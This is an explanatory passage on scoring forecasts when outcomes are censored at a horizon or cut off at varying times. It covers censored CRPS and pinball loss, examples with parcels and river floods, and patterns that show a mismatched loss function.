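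*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a Google system that writes and improves forecasting programs. In a retrospective test on COVID-19 forecasts for the same season, 14 of the resulting strategies had a lower weighted interval score than the official combined forecast. Each strategy made 624 forecasts, covering 52 jurisdictions and four horizons on only three forecast dates. Errors made on the same date tend to be correlated, so the test provides much less evidence than 624 independent forecasts would.

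### Outcomes that are not fully observed

Some outcomes are still unknown at the time of evaluation. A parcel may not have arrived yet, or a river may not have flooded within the seven days a forecast covers.

Dropping these cases favours forecasters who predict early events. In the simulation with 10,000 products, Taggart and colleagues scored only those that had failed within four months, about 21%. Penny, who underestimates lifetimes, then had a lower average CRPS than the correct forecaster, Hannah (0.237 against 0.315).

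The remedy, as with the quantile forecasts earlier, is to keep every case but replace any forecast or actual time beyond the horizon with the horizon itself. With a horizon of six months, Hannah wins by 0.232 to 0.275. The method also works for central intervals and whole distributions, because it leaves every quantile below the horizon unchanged.

Mean forecasts can't be scored properly from records that stop at a cutoff. Suppose a shop stops tracking parcels after 10 days. If the slowest delivery takes 20 days, the mean is 7 days, and if it takes 15, the mean is 6. The shop's records are the same in both cases, so no loss computed from them can be lowest at 7 in the first case and at 6 in the second. The 0.75-quantile, however, is 6 days in both cases. Taggart and colleagues prove this result for means in general and note that expectiles fail for the same reason.

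A short horizon can also hide real differences between forecasters. With a six-month horizon, two of the simulated forecasters had the same cut-off 0.9-quantile in about 97% of cases, because both quantiles were beyond the horizon. Ten thousand products were too few to tell the two forecasters apart, but 500,000 were enough.

Taggart and colleagues also compared two Australian systems that predict when a river will reach flood level. They used 665 forecast times, and at more than 81% of them the river stayed below the minor flood level for the whole 168-hour horizon. They averaged the scores over eight locations before applying a Diebold–Mariano test, because nearby locations flood together. For minor floods, the average cut-off CRPS was 3.29 hours for one system and 3.74 for the other, with a one-sided p-value of 0.031. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value, so the evidence is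 weaker than it first appears. The evidence was stronger for moderate and major floods.

#### When the cut-off varies

Patients in medical studies often leave at different times. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to such cases, assuming that the time a patient leaves is unrelated to the outcome, given the patient's known characteristics.

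For pinball loss, their method changes the penalty for reports that are too high. Suppose a parcel promised in 6 days arrives on day 4. At α = 0.75, the ordinary loss is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. If half the parcels still tracked on day 4 drop out of the records right afterwards, and the rest stay past day 6, each of the two days counts half and the loss is 0.25. This keeps the penalties for high and low reports in balance, because parcels that drop out before arriving add nothing to the loss for later days.

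The evaluator has to estimate the drop-out rates separately from the forecasts. Some earlier methods calculate the weights from the forecast being evaluated, and in experiments by Jonkers and colleagues such methods sometimes ranked a wrong forecast above the true distribution.

### Signs of a mismatched loss

Several patterns suggest that a loss doesn't match the statistic the forecasters were asked for:

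- Forecasts drift towards zero, or a forecast of zero beats every serious method. This is common when evaluators use absolute error for sparse demand or percentage errors for skewed quantities.
- The ranking flips between absolute and squared error. At least one of these losses doesn't match what the forecasters report, unless their distributions are symmetric. A flip between two losses for the same quantile has a different cause, since it depends on which thresholds count most.
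- The forecasts behave like another statistic. Errors that average zero suggest a mean, and equal numbers of outcomes above and below suggest a median.
- A forecaster with more information loses to one with less over many cases.
- Multiplying every forecast by the same number lowers the average loss substantially.

The last two patterns can also come from poor forecasts. To check, the evaluator can repeat the comparison with a loss that is consistent for the requested statistic. If the pattern disappears, the first loss probably caused it.
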